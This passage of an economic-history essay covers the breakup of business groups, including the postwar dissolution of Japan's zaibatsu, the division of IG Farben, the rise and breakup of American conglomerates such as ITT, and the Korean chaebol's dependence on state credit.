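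The survivors were larger than before and much more hated. In 1931 Mitsui's bank bought dollars, expecting Japan to leave the gold standard, and many people saw this as a bet against the country during a depression. Supporters of the military accused the zaibatsu of corrupting parliament. In March 1932 a member of an ultranationalist group shot and killed Takuma Dan, the head of Mitsui's holding company, outside the Mitsui Bank. (Morck and Nakamura blame naval officers for Dan's death, but those officers killed the prime minister two months later.) Mitsui removed family members from prominent posts and gave large sums to charity. Cabinets led by political parties ended that year, and the groups' connections to the parties lost most of their value.

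### Owners without control

The military governments that followed let the families keep their shares but took away the rights that came with them. From 1937 companies needed official approval to raise capital. Tax changes in 1937 and 1938 pushed the families to turn the partnerships at the top of their pyramids into joint-stock companies. This made the families dependent on dividends for income, and in November 1938 the cabinet put dividends under state control. In 1940 the planning agency, which imitated Soviet methods, announced that firms would be "set free from the control of shareholders" and began to issue production orders. By early 1945 the state was setting about ten thousand prices.

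The groups grew rapidly between 1937 and 1946. Mitsui went from 101 subsidiaries to 294, and Sumitomo from 34 to 166. Much of this growth came from war production, and planners also preferred to give orders to a few large organisations. They favoured Nissan most, because no family owned its top company. Nissan became a joint venture with the governments of Japan and Manchuria, the part of China that Japan had occupied, and received a monopoly on development projects there. The older groups paid for their expansion partly by selling shares, so the average stake that Mitsui companies held in other group companies fell from 51% in 1929 to 32% in 1943.

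Even this state did not fully control the companies. Many missed their production quotas in 1942, and officials concluded that managers were still thinking about profit. In 1943 the government responded by raising the prices it paid producers and by making one person in each munitions company responsible for its quota, with the authority to demand obedience from every worker. The families had little say in any of this. Morck and Nakamura therefore consider it an overstatement to say that the Americans took the zaibatsu from their owners, since the Japanese military had already done so in practice. But the families still held the shares, and a peacetime government could have restored their voting rights.

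### Dissolution by decree

General Douglas MacArthur, who led the occupation, wanted to rule out that possibility. According to a 1946 joint report by the US State and War Departments, the zaibatsu kept others out because their banks could deny an independent firm credit and their trading houses could cut off its supplies or its access to customers outside its district. The Americans also blamed the groups for inequality and the rise of militarism. MacArthur's economic staff included many New Dealers, who already had a model in the American campaign against pyramids.

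The Japanese government set up a Holding Company Liquidation Commission in 1946 to break up the zaibatsu under American orders. It began with the holding companies at the top of the groups. On October 8, 1946, commissioners arrived at the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices, loaded 46 sealed boxes of share and bond certificates worth ¥1.25 billion onto two trucks and drove them to a bank vault under armed guard. By late 1947 the Commission had taken all the shares owned by 83 holding companies.

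Then, in March 1947, the government named 56 members of ten zaibatsu families, who had to hand over their personal securities and resign from their companies. They also needed the Commission's permission to sell a house or a painting, and had to submit budgets for their living expenses.

The occupation removed managers too. A purge in January 1947 barred 1,335 executives from top positions in private companies, but it covered large businesses in general and missed six of Mitsui's 22 main subsidiaries. A law of January 1948 therefore targeted people the families might use as fronts. It barred 309 close relatives from senior posts in zaibatsu companies for ten years and forced out 2,798 officers, including some already removed by the earlier purge.

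The two great trading companies, Mitsui Bussan and Mitsubishi Corporation, received the harshest treatment. No new company could employ more than 100 of their former workers. Former Mitsui Bussan employees are thought to have founded as many as 220 small firms, and former Mitsubishi employees about 140.

The Commission then had to find new owners for the shares. It gave priority to employees, who could each buy up to ¥30,000 of shares at very low prices, and to residents of the towns where the companies had plants. Employees bought about 23% of the shares, and the Commission sold most of the rest through auctions and securities firms. The number of shareholders in Japan rose from 1.7 million in 1945 to 4.2 million in 1950, when individuals held about 70% of the shares of a typical company.

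Morck and Nakamura put the shares transferred at over 40% of all corporate assets, and Hamdani and colleagues write that more than a third of all assets in the economy changed hands. These figures may be too high. In a footnote, Morck and Nakamura write that the companies marked for dissolution had ¥18.4 billion in paid-in capital, or 42% of the national total. The shares that the Commission itself redistributed had a paid-in value of ¥7.6 billion, or about 17% of that total. Other seizures may account for part of the difference. Even 17% is very large for a transfer that took about five years.

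### What the families lost

The usual account is that the families received government bonds that they could not sell for ten years, by which time inflation had made them almost worthless. Ericson, in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*, disputes this. The Commission objected that the families would have nothing to live on, and in June 1947 the government changed the rules to allow payment in cash. Ericson's main evidence that the families were actually paid in cash is the memoir of Iwajiro Noda, which is not conclusive on its own because Noda chaired the Commission and had been responsible for the policy. American records suggest that the change was meant only to cover taxes and living expenses.

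According to Ericson, a wealth tax did more damage than the dissolution. In November 1946 parliament passed a one-off tax, with a top rate of 90%, to pay off the government's war debts. It took about ¥630 million from the ten main zaibatsu families, or 85% of their taxable assets. The families were still fairly wealthy afterwards, and some appear to have bought back shares that had first gone to employees.

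The sale also hurt companies that owned shares in each other. Suppose companies A and B each have a factory worth ¥100 million and ¥100 million of the other's shares, for total assets of ¥200 million. The Commission takes and sells both shareholdings, and the government keeps the money. Each company has only its factory left but as many shares outstanding as before, so its share price halves. In addition, many of the new shareholders were poor and sold quickly. The Tokyo share index fell by about half between September 1949 and July 1950.

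### Why the banks survived

A law of December 1947 extended the programme from holding companies to large operating companies, and the Commission listed 325 of them. But as the Cold War deepened, the US government wanted Japan to recover quickly and help defend the region, and it lost interest in breaking up companies. The Commission split only 11 of those it had listed.

The banks also escaped being broken up, and Morck and Nakamura offer a simpler explanation than the Cold War, which people often give as the reason. The occupation judged whether to break up a business mainly by its market share, and no single bank had a dominant share of banking. Market share was a poor measure of the banks' power to refuse credit to a group's rivals, which was what the Americans had objected to. The Cold War may still have protected the banks indirectly, by making it unlikely that anyone would reconsider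 the decision.

The families lost the banks, but the banks kept their old customers and no longer had an owner above them. The civil servants who supervised the banks also stayed. The purge removed only nine officials from the Ministry of Finance, which worked, often aggressively, to change or get around American orders.

### From scattered shareholders to keiretsu

For a few years Japan had American-style companies, with many small shareholders and nobody in control. It also had corporate raiders. In 1952 Kyujiro Fujinami, a former security guard at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, bought more than a third of Youwa Properties, which had managed land for the Mitsubishi group, and demanded seats on its board. The law did not allow Youwa to buy its own shares, so the Mitsubishi Bank and other former group companies together bought him out at ¥1,600 a share, when the market price was ¥240.

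Afterwards the managers chose a cheaper defence, cross-shareholding. Suppose twenty companies each buy 2% of every other. No single stake gives control, but each company has 19 friendly shareholders who together hold 38% of its votes. If banks and insurers from the same circle bring that above 50%, a raider can't take control. The presidents of the former Mitsubishi companies had been meeting for lunch every Friday since 1946, and the former Sumitomo and Mitsui companies had similar clubs. Parliament made cross-shareholding easier by relaxing the Anti-Monopoly Law of 1947, which had banned holding companies and barred manufacturers from owning shares in other companies. It let manufacturers own such shares again from 1949, and in 1953 it raised the limit on a bank's stake in an industrial company from 5% to 10%.

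These new groups were the keiretsu. In the 1960s three more formed around large banks, and manufacturers such as Toyota built groups of their suppliers. The ban on holding companies lasted fifty years and the old pyramids did not return, so the dissolution achieved part of its aim. But the keiretsu protected managers from shareholders even better than the zaibatsu had, because zaibatsu managers at least had to answer to the family.

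The groups and the state again depended on each other. Until the 1990s the government made it very hard for companies to issue bonds, which would have competed with bank loans. Morck and Nakamura suspect that the banks lobbied for these restrictions. In return, the banks helped the Ministry of Finance rescue weak institutions, and the ministry rewarded the banks that cooperated. Hamdani and colleagues conclude that a reform that dismantles groups but leaves financial institutions alone may simply move power from families to banks.

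Economy-wide concentration may nevertheless have fallen. In 1990 the companies in the six main presidents' clubs had 17% of the paid-in capital of listed companies outside finance, about half the share of all companies' capital that the ten largest zaibatsu had held in 1946. However, the 1990 figure leaves out the club members' many subsidiaries, so the real decline was smaller. Honda and Sony grew up outside the groups. They might not have managed this against the prewar trading houses and banks, but that can't be tested.

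### Profits before and after

Economists have used the dissolution to study whether it matters who owns a company. This is usually hard to tell, because owners choose their companies. If family firms earn more, the families may manage them well, or they may have kept the best firms for themselves. In Japan, the occupation authorities replaced the owners for reasons that had little to do with each company's prospects.

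According to Morck and Nakamura, Yishay Yafeh's 1995 study found that former zaibatsu companies had lower accounting profits in 1953 than other companies. This may be because scattered shareholders supervised managers badly. But these companies had also lost more of their experienced managers in the purges, and many had made munitions that the government never paid for. A comparison from a single year can't separate these causes.

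Miwa and Ramseyer (2003), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, compared 637 companies in 1953 with 710 in 1958. Profits were related to ownership in 1953 but not in 1958, and between those years the former zaibatsu companies had reorganised their shareholdings. Miwa and Ramseyer infer that each company has an ownership structure that suits it best, that the occupation pushed companies away from theirs, and that trading in shares brought them back within a few years.

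Their results fit that theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the companies recovered from the war and the purged managers came back after 1952. Both would have raised profits over the same five years even if ownership had not changed. Miwa and Ramseyer also found no sign that former zaibatsu companies tried to strengthen their ties to banks between 1953 and 1958, which is difficult to reconcile with accounts that put banks at the centre of the early keiretsu. In other work they go further and call the keiretsu a fable. Morck and Nakamura reply that weak companies in keiretsu received repeated bailouts, while independent companies in similar trouble did not.

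Neither study measures what the Americans mainly hoped to change. Company profits don't show whether new firms could get credit more easily, customers paid less or big business had less influence over the government. As with the American utility groups, a breakup could have lowered profits while benefiting everyone else.

### The breakup of IG Farben

The best evidence on what a breakup does to innovation comes from occupied Germany. IG Farben was the largest chemical company in the world, formed in 1925 when a cartel of German firms merged. Three of its scientists won Nobel prizes, and it accounted for 16.5% of chemical patents by German inventors. It also made synthetic fuel and rubber for the German war effort and was deeply involved in the crimes at Auschwitz. In 1952 the Allies divided it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller businesses, largely along the borders of their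 occupation zones. Because IG Farben was a single company working mostly in chemistry, its history is a better guide to breaking up a large research firm than to dismantling a pyramid.

Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, used the fact that the breakup affected some technologies much more than others. Suppose IG Farben held 60% of the patents in dyes and 60% in a second field. Its dye work had been spread equally over laboratories that later went to BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, so each of the three ended up with 20%. Its work in the second field had all been done at a site that went to Bayer, so Bayer took over the whole 60%. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the owners' percentage shares. The part due to IG Farben and its successors falls from 60² = 3,600 to 3 × 20² = 1,200 in dyes and stays at 3,600 in the second field. If competition encourages innovation,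 patenting should rise in dyes relative to the second field.

Poege calculated this change for each chemical technology from prewar patents, as if the breakup had happened before the war, so that wartime events could not distort it. He then followed patenting in each technology over time. Until 1952, patenting in the technologies that the breakup would affect followed the same trend as in the others. Afterwards it rose strongly in the affected technologies, and the gap between the two groups lasted.

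Most of the increase came from German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben. The average quality of patents, which Poege estimated from their texts, dropped at first but recovered within a few years, so firms were not just filing more patents for the same amount of research. IG Farben's successors also patented more than before, in absolute terms and compared with a benchmark built from German electronics firms. That industry faced many of the same postwar difficulties, but the Allies had not broken up its two leaders, Siemens and AEG.

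This result depended on the overlap between the successors. IG Farben had at least 25 research laboratories, and almost all of its main factories made a broad range of chemicals. Each large successor therefore started with its own scientists, plants and products, and all three invested heavily in plastics and synthetic fibres. They often found different approaches to the same problem, and their research became more specialised over time. Other firms could learn from all of them. Poege thinks these knowledge spillovers explain more of the increase than competition for customers does, because patenting rose most clearly among firms that worked on similar technology.

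Dissolving the zaibatsu did not automatically create competitors. Separating Mitsui's bank from its mines produced two independent companies, but they had never competed with each other and did not start afterwards. Dividing IG Farben created three competitors in the same fields, which was possible only because it had kept so much duplicate capacity. A company built around one shared asset, such as an AI model, may have much less to divide.

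The result has limits because it comes from one company's breakup in the unusual postwar years. Poege checked for the effects of war damage, dismantled factories and the division of Germany, but a single case can't show how often other breakups would succeed. IG Farben also had no reason to expect a breakup, and a firm that did could concentrate its research in one place to make itself harder to divide. Writing in ProMarket, Poege warns that repeated breakups would probably discourage companies from investing and growing. West Germany avoided this problem by adopting an ordinary competition law and not breaking up any more companies.

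## American conglomerates and their breakup by investors, 1960s to 1980s

The laws that removed America's corporate pyramids still let one company buy businesses in dozens of industries. In the 1960s conglomerates such as ITT and Ling-Temco-Vought (LTV) grew very quickly this way. The government tried to stop them with antitrust law and mostly failed. Investors broke up many of them in the 1980s because the parts would sell for more than the whole company.

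The conglomerates were much smaller relative to the economy than the groups of the 1930s. Klein (2001), in *Were the Acquisitive Conglomerates Inefficient?*, collected data on 36 of them for 1966 to 1974 and found average sales of about $1.5 billion a year. Together, 36 firms of that size had sales equal to roughly 5% of national output, while the Morgan group's revenues alone had once equalled about 6.5%. The largest firm in Klein's sample, Tenneco, was about one-seventh the size of Exxon. ITT was larger, but its sales of $7.3 billion in 1971 equalled about 0.6% of American output, and many of those sales were abroad.

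### Why companies bought unrelated businesses

*The Rise and Fall of the Conglomerates* (Fridson, 2026) reports that in 1964 conglomerates took part in 68% of the 91 American mergers of companies with at least $10 million in assets. In 1969 there were 192 such mergers, and conglomerates took part in 84% of them.

Merger law is one likely reason American companies diversified in the 1960s. The Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950 made it easier to block mergers between competitors, or between a supplier and its customer, and the Supreme Court applied it strictly. In 1966 the Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5% of the city's grocery sales. Executives who wanted to grow by acquisition had to look outside their own industries. *Takeovers in the '60s and the '80s* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) concludes that antitrust policy played an important role in this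 diversification.

In *Did Tough Antitrust Enforcement Cause the Diversification of American Corporations?*, Matsusaka (1996) used 549 acquisitions from 1968 to test whether antitrust law pushed companies into new industries. The authorities rarely paid attention to small mergers, so if the law had this effect, large mergers should have crossed industry lines more often than small ones. Large and small mergers crossed them equally often. Small companies may have been copying large ones, but the result suggests that the law was not the main cause of diversification.

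The stock market gave companies another reason. Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth and pay $30 a share, or 30 times earnings. The conglomerate buys a duller company that also earns $10 million but is worth only ten times its earnings, or $100 million. It pays with 3.33 million new shares of its own. The combined company earns

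$20 million ÷ 13.33 million shares = $1.50 per share.

Earnings per share have risen by 50%, although neither business earns more. If investors mistake this for growth and still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, and the next acquisition is cheaper. The method works only if the target has a lower multiple than the buyer. Companies in the same industry tend to have similar multiples, so buyers had reason to look in other industries. A buyer also has to make ever larger acquisitions to keep up the same growth rate.

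Hubbard and Palia, in *A Reexamination of the Conglomerate Merger Wave in the 1960s*, examined 392 related and unrelated mergers from 1961 to 1970. In 85% of them the buyer paid entirely in shares, and only 2% were hostile. But they think accounting alone doesn't explain the wave. The buyer's shareholders gained most when a company with plenty of money bought one that was short of it. Investors had fewer databases and analysts' reports than they do now, and risky companies found it hard to borrow, so a head office that knew its divisions well might have allocated capital better than outsiders could. This resembles the argument that business groups fill gaps in weak capital markets. However, the shareholders' gains were measured by share prices, which reflect only what investors expected at the time. Hubbard and Palia say the later breakups suggest that the expected benefits never came.

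### Harold Geneen's ITT

Harold Geneen, an accountant by training, became president of ITT in 1959, when it mostly made and ran telephone systems abroad. He bought Sheraton hotels, Avis car rental, the housebuilder Levitt, Continental Baking and Hartford Fire Insurance, among many others. By 1971 ITT had almost 400,000 employees in 67 countries.

Geneen usually kept an acquired company's managers and put them under ITT's system of business plans, detailed budgets and strict financial controls. Time's *The Clubby World of ITT* reported that division chiefs could run their businesses as they liked if profits grew by 15% a year, a rate that doubles them in five years. A chief who missed the target needed an excellent explanation. Each month Geneen summoned more than 100 executives to two meetings, one in Manhattan and one in Brussels, to go through every division's figures. The meetings often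 lasted four days. According to strategy+business, he thought that managers trained to solve problems were a conglomerate's most important resource because it could send them wherever it needed them.

The system depended on how much information Geneen could absorb. ITT had 240 profit centres by 1977. Two four-day meetings a month, at twelve hours a day, would have allowed an average of 24 minutes for each centre. Some former executives thought the company was already too big and complex for anyone else to manage, according to Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles*.

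The figures were also less informative than they looked. If ITT bought a company in November, accounting rules let it count that company's profits for the whole year. In 1971 it reported more than $54 million in gains from selling assets as operating income, including $36 million from shares that Hartford had owned. Judging from the few figures available, profits at acquired companies seem to have grown by about 10% a year under ITT. That was a good rate but below the 15% target, so ITT had to keep buying companies to make up the difference.

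In 1977 Geneen gave up day-to-day management and became chairman, while Hartford was losing money on its insurance policies. Loomis and Burke (2011), in *The dismantling of Harold Geneen's ITT*, report that his next two successors preferred selling businesses to buying them. ITT probably declined partly because one head office can supervise only so many businesses, a limit some people expect AI to remove, but this cause is hard to separate from the end of cheap acquisitions.

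### Three antitrust theories

Most of the conglomerates' acquisitions did not remove a competitor from any market, so the antitrust authorities needed other arguments against them. They developed three main arguments and applied them to any merger between companies that were neither competitors nor supplier and customer.

In reciprocal dealing, a company buys from firms on the condition, stated or implied, that they buy from it in return. Consolidated Foods, which owned food plants and grocery stores, bought Gentry, a maker of dehydrated onion and garlic, in 1951. It then encouraged food processors that wanted to sell to its stores to buy Gentry's products. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods Corp* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order to undo the purchase. Gentry's market share had risen only from about 32% to 35% by 1958, so the practice may not have achieved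 much. The Court's ruling did accept a rationale for attacking conglomerates, although Fridson writes that the courts never accepted one.

The authorities also argued that a merger could remove a potential competitor. Falstaff, a large brewer that did not sell in New England, bought the region's leading brewer, Narragansett, in 1965. The trial judge saw no harm, because Falstaff had no intention of entering New England on its own. In 1973 the Supreme Court sent the case back to him, reasoning that New England's brewers might have kept their prices down because they believed Falstaff could enter. The judge ruled for Falstaff again. In a banking case in 1974 the Court accepted the theory but required the government to show, among other things, that the buyer had a practical way to enter the market without the merger. The theory was therefore of little use against conglomerates, because it was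 hard to show, for example, that ITT would otherwise have opened its own bakeries.

Under the third theory, entrenchment, a rich parent company could make a leading firm impossible to challenge. Procter & Gamble, the country's largest advertiser, bought Clorox in 1957, when Clorox made almost half of national sales of household liquid bleach. All brands of bleach were chemically the same, so advertising largely decided which one customers bought. Procter & Gamble received volume discounts on advertising that no other bleach maker could get. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1967, and Clorox became independent again. Chicago School economists strongly criticised the Court for treating economies of scope as a reason to block the merger. They argued that lower costs usually benefit customers, even if they hurt competitors.

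This criticism prevailed. *Who's Afraid of Conglomerate Mergers?* (Witt, 2022) describes how American and European authorities came to presume that conglomerate mergers were harmless and almost stopped analysing their effects. Economists later identified circumstances in which these mergers could harm customers (OECD, *Making Online Markets More Competitive*, 2021).

None of the three theories dealt with economy-wide concentration. A commission under Philip Neal, the dean of the University of Chicago Law School, concluded that no existing law prohibited conglomerate mergers as such. It proposed a law, which Congress never passed, to stop companies with more than $500 million in revenue or $350 million in assets from buying leading firms in unrelated industries.

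### ITT, the White House and Chile

President Nixon's antitrust chief, Richard McLaren, thought existing law was strong enough to block conglomerate mergers. In 1969 he sued LTV over its purchase of a steelmaker, and ITT over its purchases of the insurer Hartford, the vending company Canteen and the fire-sprinkler maker Grinnell. In 1970 a federal court in Connecticut ruled for ITT in the Grinnell case, holding that the merger statute "means just what it says" and covers only mergers that may reduce competition.

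McLaren had planned to appeal but settled with ITT in July 1971. ITT agreed to sell Canteen, Avis, Levitt and part of Grinnell, and accepted limits on future acquisitions. It kept Hartford, the business Geneen valued most. McLaren later told the Senate that he had feared the loss of Hartford would cripple ITT financially.

Shortly before the settlement, ITT had quietly pledged at least $100,000 towards the 1972 Republican convention. In February 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published a memo, apparently by the ITT lobbyist Dita Beard, that linked the pledge to the settlement. Beard denied writing it, and Senate hearings did not establish whether she had. Richard Kleindienst, who had been deputy attorney general during the negotiations, told the senators that the White House had not pressured him. But White House recordings show that in April 1971 Nixon had ordered him to drop the Grinnell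 appeal, though Nixon soon withdrew the order. In 1974 Kleindienst pleaded guilty to failing to testify fully.

The Watergate special prosecutor investigated whether ITT had bought the settlement but charged nobody with doing so. Nixon gave his order before ITT made its pledge, so the pledge can't be the simple explanation for the order. The inquiries did establish that the president personally intervened in a case against one company. ITT had a strong reason to seek political allies in Washington because it depended on the government's decision about Hartford.

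ITT also tried to influence Chile's 1970 presidential election. It owned most of the Chilean telephone company and feared that the socialist candidate, Salvador Allende, would nationalise it. A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1975 that ITT had offered the CIA $1 million to support Allende's conservative opponent. The CIA refused the money but advised ITT on how to pass funds to the opponent secretly, and ITT gave his campaign at least $350,000. Allende won anyway, and his government took over running the telephone company in 1971. Fridson writes that ITT played a role in Allende's overthrow in 1973, but the committee did not report that ITT took part in the coup.

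### Breakup by takeover

The stock market did more damage to the conglomerates than the lawsuits did. The Dow Jones index fell by 37% from its December 1968 peak, and shares in the conglomerate Gulf & Western lost 85%, as Fridson recounts. The conglomerate in the earlier example could no longer gain from acquisitions. With its shares priced at ten times earnings, it would have to issue 10 million of them to buy the same company, and its earnings per share would stay at $1. LTV sold an airline and a cable maker in its own antitrust settlement, and in 1986 it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

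Many conglomerates survived the 1970s, but their shares were cheap and mostly held by public investors. A raider could buy enough shares to take control, sell the divisions separately and keep the profit. By the 1980s raiders could borrow the purchase price by issuing junk bonds, which pay high interest because the risk of default is high. President Reagan's administration also relaxed merger policy, so companies could again buy businesses in their own industries.

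*Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s* (Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) traced what happened after all 62 hostile bids of at least $50 million between 1984 and 1986. Within about three years, sales of divisions had raised 30% of the purchase price on average, and more than half of it in 17 cases. When Quaker Oats bought the conglomerate Anderson Clayton for $824 million, including debt, it wanted only the Gaines dog food business. It sold everything else for $535 million and also got Anderson Clayton's $240 million in cash. Gaines therefore cost Quaker about $50 million, compared with the $250 million Quaker had earlier offered for it.

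About $69 billion of assets changed hands in the 62 contests. Companies in the same or a closely related business ended up with 72% of them, and unrelated buyers with only 4.5%. Raiders mostly acted as brokers, buying diversified companies and selling the pieces to specialists. Bhagat and colleagues think this probably made the economy more efficient, but they had no detailed data on market shares and accept that competition fell in some cases. The takeovers reduced the number of industries each owner controlled but often increased concentration within each industry.

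Lichtenberg found in *Industrial De-Diversification and its Consequences for Productivity* that the average number of industries per firm fell by 14% in the late 1980s, while the share of firms in a single industry rose by 54%. But over two-thirds of the 500 largest companies were still active in at least five lines of business in 1992. ITT's own managers broke it up more slowly, selling the bakery in 1984 and splitting the company into three in 1995. When ITT announced another three-way split in 2010, the part that would keep the name had less than 4% of the company's 1971 revenue, adjusted for inflation.

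### Does diversification destroy value?

Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, gave the best-known estimate of the "conglomerate discount", the amount by which a diversified company is worth less than its parts. They estimated what each division would be worth as a separate company and added up the results. For example, suppose a company has $400 million of sales in one industry and $600 million in another. If specialists in the first industry are worth $1 for each dollar of sales, and those in the second 50 cents, the parts should be worth

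$400 million × 1.0 + $600 million × 0.5 = $700 million.

If the stock market values the company at $600 million, the discount is about 14%. Berger and Ofek found an average discount of 13 to 15% for 1986 to 1991, and a smaller one where the divisions were in related industries. They attributed part of the discount to excessive investment and to strong divisions subsidising weak ones.

However, weak companies may be more likely to diversify. A firm in a declining industry might buy other businesses because its own has poor prospects. Its shares would already be cheap before the acquisitions, so anyone comparing it with healthy specialists would wrongly attribute the low price to diversification. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, used three statistical methods to allow for this choice. The discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga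 (2004) estimated how likely each firm was to diversify, given its characteristics, and found that the discount disappeared when firms that diversified were compared with similar firms that did not.

Diversified companies can also trade at a discount because the businesses they acquired were already discounted. Villalonga reports that Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, attributed at least half of the discount to this. Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, raise the more basic problem that the original method compares large, old companies with small, young ones, which tend to have higher valuations whether or not they diversify.

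These criticisms give reason to doubt that diversification in general cost shareholders 15%. They give less reason to doubt that it hurt the conglomerates of the 1960s, which were more diversified than the typical company in such studies. Klein found no significant discount for these conglomerates in 1966 to 1968. By 1972 to 1974 they were worth on average 20 cents less per dollar of capital than comparable specialists, but the median gap was only 4 cents, so a few very poor performers probably account for much of the average. In *The Profitability of Mergers*, Ravenscraft and Scherer (1985) looked at profits instead of share prices. They found that profitability fell more after mergers than they would have expected, and that conglomerate buyers did worst.

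The raiders could profit by selling a conglomerate's parts for more than they had paid for the whole, whatever had caused the discount. They would have had no such reason to break up a conglomerate whose businesses were worth more together, however much economic or political power it had.

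## Groups raised on state credit and licences, 1950s to 1997

While investors were building and then breaking up the American conglomerates, the largest business groups in South Korea, Indonesia and India depended mainly on their governments. Korean groups needed loans from state-controlled banks, many Indonesian groups needed President Suharto's favour, and Indian groups needed a licence for almost every large factory. Each government could have ruined at least some of its large groups by withholding these things, but all three had trouble using that power to get the groups to do what the government wanted.

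### Arrests and loans in Korea

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961 and ruled until 1979. His government soon passed a law against "illicit wealth" and used it to arrest hundreds of businessmen, or seize their assets, for profiting from corruption under an earlier president. Scholars have often cited these arrests as evidence that the Korean state dominated its family-controlled groups, the chaebol.

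The political scientist David Kang, in *Crony Capitalism* (2002), draws a different conclusion from what happened next. Park let the thirteen businessmen with the largest fines go abroad to look for foreign loans, which no other Koreans could do. When they returned, they proposed an industrial port at Ulsan, and the government started on it immediately. Many also agreed to build factories with government loans under Park's first five-year plan, instead of paying their fines at once. The government expected shares in the factories as payment, but when the factories were finished, the owners paid in cash and so kept control of companies that Park's officers had hoped to nationalise.

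The state held power over the chaebol mainly through credit. It controlled the banks, which lent at far lower rates than the informal "curb" market, where interest averaged 61.4% a year in 1964. A group that borrowed 100 million won from a bank at 20% would save about 41 million won a year compared with the curb market. According to Kang, the usual kickback to politicians in the 1960s was 10 to 20% of the loan. The interest saved would cover even a 20% kickback in about six months. In 1964 nine chaebol received 38% of all bank lending, and all nine had relatives in powerful positions in the ruling party or the civil service.

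The economist Alice Amsden argued in 1989 that Korea differed from other countries with subsidised credit because its government demanded results in return. On this view, a firm that met its export targets could expect more cheap loans, and one that missed them risked losing state support. Exports were a sensible measure because a firm's political connections at home gave foreign customers no reason to buy a bad product.

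Kang accepts that Korean companies exported much of what they made, but he doubts that the government enforced its standards. A man who had worked in the chairman's office of one of the largest chaebol told him that the chairman decided what the trade figures should be and staff like him had to find a way to produce them. One interview can't show how common this was. Kang relies more on evidence that the loans paid for capacity that went unused. Hyundai's car factory ran at 26% of capacity in 1972, and the whole car industry ran at 49% in 1979. These figures suggest he may be right, but a new export industry may need years to fill its factories even if the government chooses borrowers well.

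Park's rescue of indebted companies is the clearest evidence against strict discipline. By 1972 many companies could not repay their curb loans, and the chairman of the main business federation asked Park for help in person. On August 3 Park issued an emergency decree that froze the loans. Borrowers had to pay nothing for three years and could then spread repayment over five. The companies with the most debt, often the worst managed, gained the most.

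Groups that offended the president fared much worse. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power after Park's death, expected large donations to a foundation he had created. Hyundai gave it 5.15 billion won and Samsung 4.5 billion. The head of Kukje, the seventh-largest chaebol, with 38,000 employees, refused to give much. In 1985 the government cut off Kukje's loans and refused to honour its cheques, and the group was bankrupt within weeks. Kukje had heavy debts, but so did every other chaebol. Kim Hyung-wook, who had run Park's intelligence agency and later testified against him, named ten companies that Park had destroyed or taken over because their owners were not loyal enough. The state punished these groups for disloyalty, which did nothing to make them more efficient.

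### Mutual hostages

Kang developed his explanation by comparing Korea with the Philippines. He argues that who can exploit whom depends on the combination of whether a country's leader controls the party and the civil service and whether business is concentrated in a few large groups.

| | Business concentrated | Business dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader in control** | Mutual hostages, with moderate corruption (Korea before 1987) | The state plunders business (the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos) |
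| **Power divided** | Business overwhelms the state with demands (Korea after 1987) | Little corruption, because nobody can extract much (the Philippines after 1986) |

Before 1987 Korea's president could bankrupt a chaebol by stopping its loans, but the chaebol had become too important for him to do this freely. In 1975 the twenty largest produced 14.7% of the country's output outside agriculture, up from 10.9% two years earlier. Their debts made them dangerous to the state as well as dependent on it. In the 1970s the thirty largest chaebol owed on average 366 won for every 100 won of their owners' money. A company with 466 won of assets and 366 won of debt has nothing left for its owners once its assets lose

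100 ÷ 466 ≈ 21%

of their value. Any further loss falls on the lenders, which in Korea were largely banks under state control.

The government's attempts to reorganise the car industry show how this weakened its threats. In 1980 it ordered Hyundai to merge its car business with Daewoo's and told Kia to stop making passenger cars. The plan failed, as earlier plans to create a single national carmaker had. An attempt in the late 1970s to merge the makers of power-generating equipment also failed, even though the government granted Hyundai almost everything it asked for. Kang cites Byung-sun Choi, who argued that control of credit made the government's threats less believable. Investors knew that cutting off the money would probably hurt the regime more than it hurt them.

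Although the groups were hard to punish, Chun could destroy Kukje, probably partly because it was smaller than the largest ones. In 1975 the groups ranked sixth to tenth each produced about 0.7% of output outside agriculture, half the average for the top five. A government can survive the loss of one group of that size, and the example frightens the others, but reorganising an industry means confronting several of the largest groups at once. The government also found it easier to keep a group out of an industry than to remove one. It stopped Samsung from making cars throughout the 1980s, when Samsung had no car workers to lose their jobs and no loans for car-making to default on.

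One weakness of Kang's account is that he judges from case studies how firmly a leader was in control, so he may be inferring the balance of power from the outcome it is supposed to explain. He also says that mutual hostages only limit how far each side can exploit the other, and do not by themselves make companies efficient. Korea's economy grew by an average of 8.8% a year between 1960 and 1996, compared with 3.9% in the Philippines, but Korea also had land reform, a great deal of American aid and a hostile neighbour that gave its rulers a reason to want growth. The account is therefore better at explaining why neither side plundered the other than why Korea became rich.

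### The balance moves towards the chaebol

Mass protests in 1987 forced Chun to allow a free presidential election. Politicians now had to compete for votes in extremely expensive campaigns. Chung Ju-yung, Hyundai's founder, said he had personally given about 1 billion won a year to Park, 5 billion to Chun and 10 billion to Roh Tae-woo, who won the 1987 election. Prices rose and Hyundai grew over this period, so the payments may not have become a heavier burden. But power was now divided among many more people. One businessman told Kang that he had needed more than 100 bribes to build a factory, whereas under Park and Chun he could have paid at the top and worried less about lower officials.

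Meanwhile the four largest chaebol kept growing, from 5.7% of national output in 1986 to 9.3% in 1995. Korea was also gradually opening its financial markets, which gave companies other places to borrow, and by September 1997 they owed $51 billion abroad. Kang argues that without strict supervision, freer markets can strengthen groups that depend on political favours, by giving large firms new opportunities to buy favourable policies.

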